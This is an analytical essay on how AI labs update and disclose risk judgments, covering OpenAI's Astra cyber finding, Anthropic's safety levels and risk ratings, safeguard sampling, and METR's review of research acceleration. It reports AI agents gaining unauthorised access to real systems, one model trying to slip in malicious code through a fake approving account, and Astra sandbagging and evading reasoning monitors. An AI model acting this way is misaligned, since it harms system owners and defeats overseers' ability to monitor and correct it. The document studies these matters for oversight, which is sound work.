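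IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, classifies substances by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer. About every five years it invites nominations for what to reconsider, and an advisory group ranks them by how many people encounter the substance and whether there is enough new evidence to justify an evaluation. This directs effort to the verdicts most likely to change, whereas a fixed review cycle treats every document alike. IARC can also revise downward, as it did with coffee, which it classed as a possible cause of bladder cancer in 1991. In 2016 it concluded that the evidence was too weak to classify coffee at all. That revision took 25 years, so a lab that ranked its judgments for review in this way would also need to set a maximum time between reviews.

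### Updates to the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an IPCC assessment for AI. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts contribute, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

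The first International AI Safety Report was out of date when it was published. The writing had finished in early December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced much stronger test results for its model o3. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, added a note explaining that the results could mean faster progress and higher risks than the text suggested. This was quick because he could sign the note himself, without asking a hundred experts to renegotiate the chapters.

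Bengio's team later made such updates more regular. It published two short "key updates" between the two editions, one in October 2025 on capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on safeguards and risk management. These updates gave policymakers new findings months before the next full edition. But because they are separate documents, readers have to work out which passages of the previous edition no longer hold. A lab that supplements its risk report this way should list the claims that the supplement replaces.

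The report mostly handles disagreement by describing it. For example, it says that experts differ on how soon very capable systems will arrive, without giving names or counting votes. This suits a question that divides the whole field, but it is less informative about whether any contributors objected to the wording of a particular conclusion. The interim edition of May 2024 was more explicit. It had a short section for differing views, in which Ireland's representative on the advisory panel objected that the language could make humanity's prospects look bleak whatever anyone did. The objection took up a few lines, and the report's conclusions did not change.

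### Does visible dissent help the wrong people?

Many experts have a serious reason for preferring to settle their disagreements in private. Companies have used scientific doubt to delay regulation, most notoriously in the tobacco industry, where an executive wrote in 1969 that doubt was "our product". Such a company can quote a minority opinion as the view of a respected source. Dissents at an AI lab could be used in the same way. Campaigners could quote one to argue that the lab knew its model was dangerous, and the lab's own lobbyists could quote another to argue that the safeguards were unnecessary.

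Research on public opinion partly supports this worry. In a 2020 review of experiments on communicating uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that telling people that experts disagree often had negative effects, such as making them trust the science less. Giving them a range or a probability usually did no harm. So a lab might lose less trust by publishing a range that covers its experts' views than by announcing that they are split. But a range would hide the reasons for the dissent, which in many cases are the most useful part. A range published in 2002, for example, would not have shown that the dispute over Iraq depended on aluminium tubes.

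Leaving out a disagreement can do more harm than disclosing it if the omission comes out later. The emails that hackers took from the University of East Anglia in 2009 included a discussion of a graph made in 1999 for the cover of a climate report. The researchers had left out recent tree-ring data that did not match measured temperatures. Scientists had discussed the mismatch openly in journals, but the researchers did not tell the graph's readers about it. An independent inquiry found no dishonesty but called the graph misleading because the researchers had not explained what they had done. A sentence of explanation at the time would have attracted little attention, but in the emails the omission looked like a conspiracy.

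A frontier lab can't count on avoiding these problems by hiding its internal disagreements, because its employees move to competitors, talk to journalists and sometimes testify in court. Hiding disagreements also does harm even if they stay secret, because governments and customers then act on a verdict that looks firmer than it is.

Misuse of a dissent is easier to limit when the dissent is specific. Greene and Keller disputed one estimate and gave their reasons, so it was easy to correct anyone who cited them against the whole report. A lab could likewise publish which claim a dissenter rejects, how many other assessors agree with the dissenter, and how the majority responds. It would not have to name the dissenters, who may be arguing against the people who decide whether they keep their jobs. EFSA's experts can sign a minority opinion at little risk because most of them work for universities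 and public institutes.

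## Provisional findings and conditions for reopening a judgment

The EFSA expert who wanted to make the bisphenol A limit temporary was asking for a judgment that readers would expect to change. AI labs have begun to publish such judgments. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. Twenty-five days later, it announced that Astra had reached that level. The second statement did not contradict the first, so in the model of the bar, *R*, the penalty for reversing oneself, was close to zero.

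### Astra in August and September 2026

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks of every severity on them, without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

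In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. It published no scores. It tightened security around Astra, paused any work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had volunteered the news of the delay.

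This pause was separate from an earlier, broader one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models for two weeks. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but that pause delayed it too. The pause after the August finding applied only to Astra work that did not meet the new security rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that a significant number of these tasks were still on hold on August 18, as was its largest planned training run. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

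The evidence OpenAI published on September 1 was much more specific. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that were still unknown. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

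| Date (2026) | OpenAI's position on Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Cannot rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
| August 18 | May meet Critical | Kept its largest training run on hold and moved safety work to secure systems first |
| August 28 | No new statement | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| September 1 | Meets Critical | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
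| September 3 | Meets Critical | Released the model, with tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work |

The verdict still required some judgment because the expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system, while the definition calls for "many" systems.

The provisional finding let OpenAI take the precautions it could start at once, before it had proof, while it kept testing. If the rule had allowed only two verdicts, OpenAI would have had to choose in early August between carrying on as before and declaring the threshold crossed on a few days' evidence.

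But the episode is a weak test of whether OpenAI would confirm a finding that would block a release. By September 1 it had safeguards it considered good enough, and it said so in the same post as the verdict. The finding therefore no longer threatened to block the release, and *C* was much smaller. OpenAI did lose something by the delay, since a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was already some weeks late. We don't know what OpenAI would have announced if the tests had been equally alarming but the safeguards had needed another year.

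OpenAI also did not set a date for deciding or describe a result that would have cleared Astra. This turned out not to matter, because hacking ability is relatively quick to prove. A lab can run thousands of attacks on its own computers and see whether each one works. Where proof takes longer, a lab that sets no deadline or standard for clearing a model can keep saying "cannot rule out" for years.

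### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

Anthropic acted on a provisional judgment about biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, under ASL-3, the third of its safety levels. ASL-3 added classifier filters and stronger protection against theft. Anthropic's policy required it for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, but it had not concluded that Opus 4 could provide such help.

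One reason was a small trial in which people spent up to two days drafting plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Opus 4's system card, participants with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. The trial could not show whether better plans would lead to more success in a laboratory, where much of the skill comes from practice.

Hong and colleagues supplied some of that evidence in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models while attempting five laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the AI group did somewhat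 better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

This doesn't show that the precaution was unnecessary. So few people finished in either group that the trial could hardly have detected a difference in the main result, and the plausible effects include both a slight hindrance and a large benefit. The models were also out of date. The laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.6.

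### Why precautions rarely come down

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found Opus 4 was below the threshold. Its current policy, version 3.4, leaves less room for this. In it, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections and to keep its measures at least as robust over time, even if the details change. Even if a trial fully cleared its models, Anthropic would have to rewrite this promise before lowering the protections.

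No frontier lab appears to have publicly withdrawn a precautionary classification from a model. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology in July 2025, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm, and kept that level for its later flagship models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions in passing what may be the closest thing to a reduction: Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026. The looser safeguards are less of a nuisance to ordinary biologists, but Anthropic could have loosened them without concluding that the model was less dangerous than it had feared.

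A lab has little to gain from lowering a classification. Once it has built the filters and trained people to run them, keeping them costs much less than introducing them did. A more capable successor will usually arrive before the evidence about the old model does, so clearing the old model has little commercial value. And if the lab turns out to be wrong, people will remember that it removed the protections. These are reasonable grounds for keeping a cheap precaution, but they are less convincing when the precaution is expensive or keeps researchers from doing useful work.

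A lab could make a precaution easier to lift by stating in advance what evidence would be enough, but the wording matters. Suppose Anthropic had promised in 2025 to reconsider if a randomised trial found no significant benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues' result would have met that condition, even though it was compatible with AI more than doubling novices' chances of success on a typical task. Small trials often find no significant difference because they have too few participants to detect one. A better condition would be that the trial rules out a benefit above some level, such as a 50% improvement. Hong and colleagues' trial would not have met that condition, but a larger one might.

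A lab can also meet a threshold's requirements without settling whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic did this after finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed its research threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It still judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but published the report anyway, so less depended on whether that judgment was right.

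### Reports every three to six months

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, each regular risk report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has analysed. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

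Both triggers concern new models, so neither covers problems found in an older one, such as a safeguard that has stopped working. Anthropic must discuss lapses in its safeguards in the next regular report, along with its decisions to use new models internally and any goals it has missed. But the policy does not say that Anthropic must correct an earlier risk rating.

Anthropic nevertheless did so in August 2026. From May 2025 until April 2026, its filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, which marked 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's teams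 or from contractors whose job was to attack the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The February risk report had not considered these platforms. Anthropic therefore retroactively raised its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It could have described only the present risk, but it corrected the earlier rating because one of its premises had been false. It also wrote that it now thought other undiscovered problems of this kind were more likely. But Anthropic did not publish the correction until August 14, although the filters had been working again since April. A third trigger, for the discovery that a published claim about a safeguard was false, would have led Anthropic to publish it sooner.

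### From "very low" to "low"

The change that drew more attention in August applied to misalignment in high-stakes settings. This category covers the risk that AI systems with extensive access, such as those inside an AI company, will carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. It doesn't cover criminals who use Claude to break into computers, because Anthropic's policy has no separate category for cyberattacks. It also doesn't cover future models, except where today's models could corrupt them.

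For most of a year, Anthropic had described this risk in nearly the same words, although not always for the same set of models. The pilot report by Bowman and colleagues and Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 both called the risk "very low". In a later report on a single model, Anthropic kept "very low" but added that the risk was higher than before, an increase that readers would have missed if they compared only the labels.

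The move to "low" followed two sets of incidents described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On July 30 the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times. An outside firm had misconfigured a test environment, mistakenly giving the models internet access. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately provided internet access. Both sets of tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

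The institute had run one challenge 122 times with several models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious one, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project by using a second fake account to approve the change. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published the report.

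The report's coverage date was July 15, and the institute's runs took place between July 25 and 28. Anthropic could have left the results for the next report, but it used them to change the rating, which is how a periodic report should treat important late evidence. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic found its own three incidents only because the events at OpenAI had prompted a review of old test runs. An accident at one lab is therefore a good condition for reopening judgments at the others.

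Anthropic wrote that it had raised the rating because of greater uncertainty, and that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". In intelligence analysts' terms, its confidence had fallen more than its estimate of the likelihood had risen. The company also had Mythos 5 check the draft against internal documents, and published the result. According to that check, the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The published result omitted how many people disagreed and which evidence they disagreed about.

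It is hard to say what would bring the rating back down. Mowshowitz, who leans towards "medium", notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" don't seem to have strict definitions. If Anthropic finished its investigation and concluded that the incidents reflect badly arranged tests more than dangerous models, nobody outside the company could say whether the rating should fall, or whether keeping it at "low" would be caution or lock-in. METR's later outside review does not help, because it dealt with automated research. A lab that publishes a provisional rating should at least give a rough probability and say what it is waiting to learn.

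### Dynamic safety cases

Engineers in other industries have worked on a more systematic way to keep a safety judgment up to date. They often write a safety case before a system goes into service, but it can become outdated as the system and its surroundings change. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Habli used an aviation example to propose that engineers monitor a system in use and revise the safety case as they learn more. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, similarly uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case, each with a limit set in advance. If a measurement passes its limit, the claim is no longer supported, even if nobody has been hurt.

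Cârlan and colleagues adapted this approach to AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). The lab breaks its argument into claims and records which claims depend on which. For each important claim, it chooses a measurement that would come out differently if the claim were false. When a measurement passes a set limit, software flags the claim and everything that depends on it, and staff must repair the argument or withdraw the conclusion. The paper demonstrates the method on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities.

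The eight numbered claims in Anthropic's August argument about misalignment already provide the necessary structure. For Claim 1, about covert capabilities, a suitable indicator would be how often a model completes a forbidden task without its monitors noticing, in tests where staff instruct it to try. Part of Claim 5 depends on the idea that a model planning serious sabotage would have to think about it many times and would probably be caught at least once. For that claim, one confirmed case of a model reasoning towards such a plan might be enough to reopen the argument.

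The case of Astra shows why labs need to set the limits in advance. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected and sometimes got away with sabotage tasks. OpenAI noted that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall. OpenAI was candid about these results and promised to keep investigating, but it named no evasion rate at which it would stop relying on the monitors. Without one, a team that sees the rate rise slightly with each new model may never find an obvious moment to object.

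Indicators can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's list of eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, arguing that a company that has prepared for eight dangers has learned little about how it would cope with a ninth. Few people would have put a test agent breaking into Hugging Face on such a list. A lab therefore also needs a general condition that any serious incident the safety case did not anticipate reopens the whole argument.

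### When should failures reopen a claim?

Suppose the lab that makes Heron has classed the model as over its threshold and sells it with safeguards. The lab claims these safeguards block at least 99% of attempts to use Heron to break into networks. That figure is plausible. In OpenAI's tests, Astra by itself refused 91.5% of cyber requests that used jailbreaks. If a separate filter caught 90% of the rest, the total blocked would be 99.15%.

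Every week the lab draws a random sample of 1,000 attempts, and staff check how many succeeded. If the true success rate is exactly 99%, they will find ten failures on average, but the number will vary by chance, so the lab has to decide how many failures are too many.

If safeguards are working exactly as claimed, a weekly check that raises an alarm at 19 or more failures has a 0.7% chance of a false alarm in any week, and about a 30% chance of at least one over a year of 52 checks. That seems tolerable if a false alarm means only a few days' work. A common statistical convention is to react to results that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, which here would lower the limit to 16. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year would then be 92%, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

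The lab also needs to know how likely it is to miss a real decline in the safeguards. If they deteriorate until they block only 98% of attempts, twice as many get through. A sample of 1,000 would then reach the limit of 19 failures in 62% of weeks, so the lab would have about a 95% chance of noticing within three weeks. With a sample of 100 and a limit of four failures, it would notice in just 14% of weeks.

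Under the rule described so far, the lab keeps its claim unless the data contradict it. The lab could instead require the data to support the claim. In a sample of 1,000, that would take four failures or fewer, because safeguards that blocked only 99% would produce so few failures less than 5% of the time. Many samples will neither contradict the claim nor support it.

| Failures in 1,000 attempts | What the sample shows | What the lab does |
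|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Supports the claim | Renews the claim |
| 5 to 18 | Neither establishes nor contradicts it | Keeps sampling and pools the results |
| 19 or more | Contradicts the claim | Reopens the argument |

The middle row is a small version of Karnofsky's grey zone, except that the lab can get out of it by collecting more data. If the safeguards really block 99.5% of attempts, a single week's sample has only a 44% chance of supporting the claim. After four weeks, the lab has 4,000 attempts and about a 98% chance of seeing 29 or fewer safeguard failures, which would support the claim.

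Collecting a representative sample of attacks is harder than doing the arithmetic. If a lab counts only the attempts its filters detected, it will miss the ones that got past them, and its safeguards will look almost perfect. It could have people check randomly chosen conversations, but if one in 100,000 is an attack, they would have to read about 100 million conversations to find 1,000 attacks. In practice, the lab would probably plant its own attacks in ordinary traffic. This measures how well the safeguards stop known techniques, so staff would need to keep adding new ones.

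Sampling is an even weaker check on rare events. Anthropic's monitors examine 25% of some kinds of internal traffic and 0.2% of others. For a 95% chance that at least one case was sampled, a model would have to misbehave 11 times at the 25% rate and about 1,500 times at the 0.2% rate. Finding no misbehavior at the lower rate is therefore poor evidence that none occurred.

The lab should also check that its monitoring works, because filters that are off record no harmful requests even when there are some. Anthropic's filters were off on the contractor platforms for eleven months and recorded no harmful requests there. Some of those contractors were attacking the safeguards as part of their job, so working filters should have recorded such requests regularly. Heron's maker could add a lower limit, so that a week in which the filters catch nothing also reopens the claim.

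Even if safeguards do block 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The share of attempts blocked is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards will stop a determined attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) addresses this by having testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and by updating the estimate while the model is in use. A single failure can also matter more than the overall rate. If a user gets a complete, working attack on a hospital's network from the model, the lab should reopen the claim that day, even if the other 999 attempts in the sample failed.

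The consequences of reopening a judgment will affect how honestly staff count failures. If 19 failures automatically took Heron off the market, the people checking the sample would have a strong reason to decide that the nineteenth was not a failure. The first consequence should be mild enough that nobody minds triggering it. Heron's maker might attach a notice to the published claim within a day, give staff two weeks to find the cause, and make new customers wait in the meantime. If staff didn't find the cause in that time, the claim would lapse, and only customers the lab had vetted could use Heron until a new sample supported the claim.

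## Outside review and the Anthropic research-acceleration threshold

In its risk report of August 14, 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Staff from METR then spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and published a review that partly disagreed with the report. On November 10, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold in its safety framework for a doubling of research speed. Public documents show the order of events, but Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence behind the change.

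### What counts as a doubling

The current policy, which Zinner quotes, gives Anthropic two ways to meet the threshold. The first is to build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 system card that the model did not seem close to this. The second, on which the November decision was based, is to observe or expect its models to improve so fast that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate.

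To judge whether the threshold has been met, Anthropic has to compare the current pace of progress with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring still more acceleration if it continues.

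Anthropic notes in the policy that doubling the pace of progress differs from doubling researchers' productivity. People often confuse the two, but doubling productivity is much easier. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026), giving a personal opinion, estimated productivity from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

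A figure like 12 could be consistent with a much smaller change in the pace of progress. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for training runs that AI cannot shorten. Improving the model then takes 1/24 + 1/2, or about 54%, of the original time, so progress is only 1.8 times as fast. The even split is invented for illustration, but developers do have to wait for training runs. In this example, faster coding could never make overall progress more than twice as fast, because the waiting time would remain.

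### The August report in two versions

The August report covered Anthropic's models up to July 15, including the unreleased Model 2. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup of 2025, but believed its models had become a key factor in the faster trend since then. Its leading indicators, which should show a change early, pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2.

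The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this statement with the public wording. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, Anthropic would make two years of progress, measured at the baseline pace, in a year and about six days.

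METR thought that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. This criticism seems right, because a reader of the public version would have assumed that Anthropic was still some distance below the threshold, when its own staff thought it might already have reached it. The public wording left out the uncertainty, much as the 2002 white paper on Iraq did.

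The verdict was easier to defend than the wording. METR's review of the report's section on automated research found it plausible that the July models had crossed what METR called an "early warning threshold", though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR published its own view, the balance of opinion and the objection to the wording together, which is more than the agencies' footnotes in 2002 or most system cards offer. METR accepted the low risk rating, so the dispute was only about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

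### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The review was part of a larger investigation into how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it from August 12 to October 29, or about half a year of one person's time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staffing, computing power, AI use and the performance of models that Anthropic had not released. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

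Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them. The date each model became available to most employees was useful because an outsider who knows only the release dates can't tell when a model started helping with research, and never learns about models that stay inside the company.

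The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval reflects error in each model's score but not doubts about the method. For example, METR had to choose which models to include and make an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Different choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it added models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make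 the later increase look bigger than it was.

The unreleased models' scores make a lasting acceleration more likely. The public models' scores alone could also be explained by a single jump in progress when Anthropic introduced its Mythos class of models, with progress otherwise continuing as before. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal scores rule out this explanation. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Brinsa reports more cautiously that the internal scores made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

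METR judged overall, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and some team members disagreed with the majority. A benchmark can show whether a model finds the answer to a clear question, but much of research consists of deciding which question to ask, so the restriction to well-specified tasks is a serious one.

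*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation for the acceleration. METR was less confident about AI's share. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. One told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

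AI's share of the speedup matters because the threshold mentions both the old pace and the pace Anthropic would now achieve without AI. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. Progress has therefore doubled compared with the old pace, but it is only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Doubling that second baseline would require 2.4 times the old pace. Two people could accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree about whether the threshold has been met if they weighted the two comparisons differently.

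Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thought the report and the policy's text together implied that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This doesn't contradict the majority who leaned the other way, because their judgment was about July 15 and Cotra's was about November. The answer can easily change from "probably not yet" to "yes" over four months in a period of acceleration.

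### Three filings and a system card

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. To do this in the United States, a company must file a prospectus describing its business and the main risks to investors. Anthropic filed three versions in just over two weeks.

| Date (2026) | Document | What Anthropic told readers |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Public risk report | Acceleration was below a factor of 2 |
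| October 26 | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had missed one in this way before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | The model had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expectations |

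The change on November 2 got less attention than the one a week later, but it bears directly on whether a lab can correct itself in time. In November Anthropic admitted that a risk it had described to investors in October as a possibility had already occurred. It explained that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". By the time a model's benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that produced the model is over.

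It makes sense that a company can meet the threshold by expecting a doubling, because a lab that waited for the scores would always be deciding about research it had already done. In the second amendment, Anthropic relied on this part of the rule and explained that its finding did not rest on what it had observed from current models. It also removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

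The system card is consistent with this because pace is measured across a series of models, and the next few can arrive twice as fast even if no single one is remarkable. But because Anthropic could meet the threshold without any one model meeting it, the card alone was an incomplete answer. Anthropic wrote in the card that it planned to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration, which matter most for judging whether it has met the threshold.

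A forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for a future model but could not discuss them. If the next models disappoint, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the determination was wrong. Anthropic could fix this by publishing a range for how fast it expects AECI to rise over the next six months, along with the result that would make it withdraw the determination.

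It was odd to tell prospective shareholders first. Two days after the second amendment, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report. The wider public learned of it mainly from the press. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report from November 19, cites a *Financial Times* story that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. It also reports criticism from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and from its chair, Max Tegmark, who objected to Anthropic's race towards AI that can build itself.

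Anthropic had told investors that it was still assessing the data and working out what meeting the threshold would imply, and that more reports would follow. Version 3.4 of the policy was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, so the company had changed its judgment without then rewriting the rule. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log its development work and make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined.

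Under the old policy, a similar finding could have forced a pause, but in November 2026 the company could announce it and carry on. This is the most relevant case so far for Karnofsky's view that heavy consequences distort risk assessment, but it is weak evidence because much else had changed.

### What prompted the change?

Anthropic announced its determination on November 10, five days after METR published its review, but it's unclear from the dates whether the review prompted the decision. Anthropic must have read METR's text before publication, since it decided what to redact. Its November 2 warning that it might "imminently" meet the threshold could therefore already reflect METR's findings, or the company could have reached the same view independently. Anthropic may also have made the decision several days before announcing it.

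Anthropic seems to have been heading this way before METR finished its report. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argued in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the industry should slow down. On October 19 the company published a roadmap that treated the speed of research as a policy question in its own right, and it planned to produce a framework on it by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer and so one of the two people who approve Anthropic's risk assessments, wrote after METR's report came out that many of its conclusions matched his own.

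The speedup estimates were also changing. Mowshowitz recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and that a later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 includes more of the recent internal models. These estimates may not all measure the same thing, but a company that saw them rise would have had reason to revise its risk judgment without outside help.

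The share offering could have made Anthropic more candid or more eager to announce a crossing. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company has reason not to leave out anything important. They may also like the idea that a company's product is speeding up its own development. In the model of the bar, *C*, the cost of declaring a crossing, would be negative if this appeal outweighed the burdens of the safety policy. Anthropic would then have had a commercial reason to announce the finding early, and the announcement would be weaker evidence of candour than it looks.

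Drafts and minutes from the last week of October could show which of these explanations is right. If Anthropic's assessors concluded that the threshold was met before they saw METR's draft, the review affected at most the timing. If they changed their minds after reading it, that would be a clear success for outside review.

There is better evidence from the spring that METR's reviews change what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the corresponding section of the February risk report. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. It had also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could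 speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

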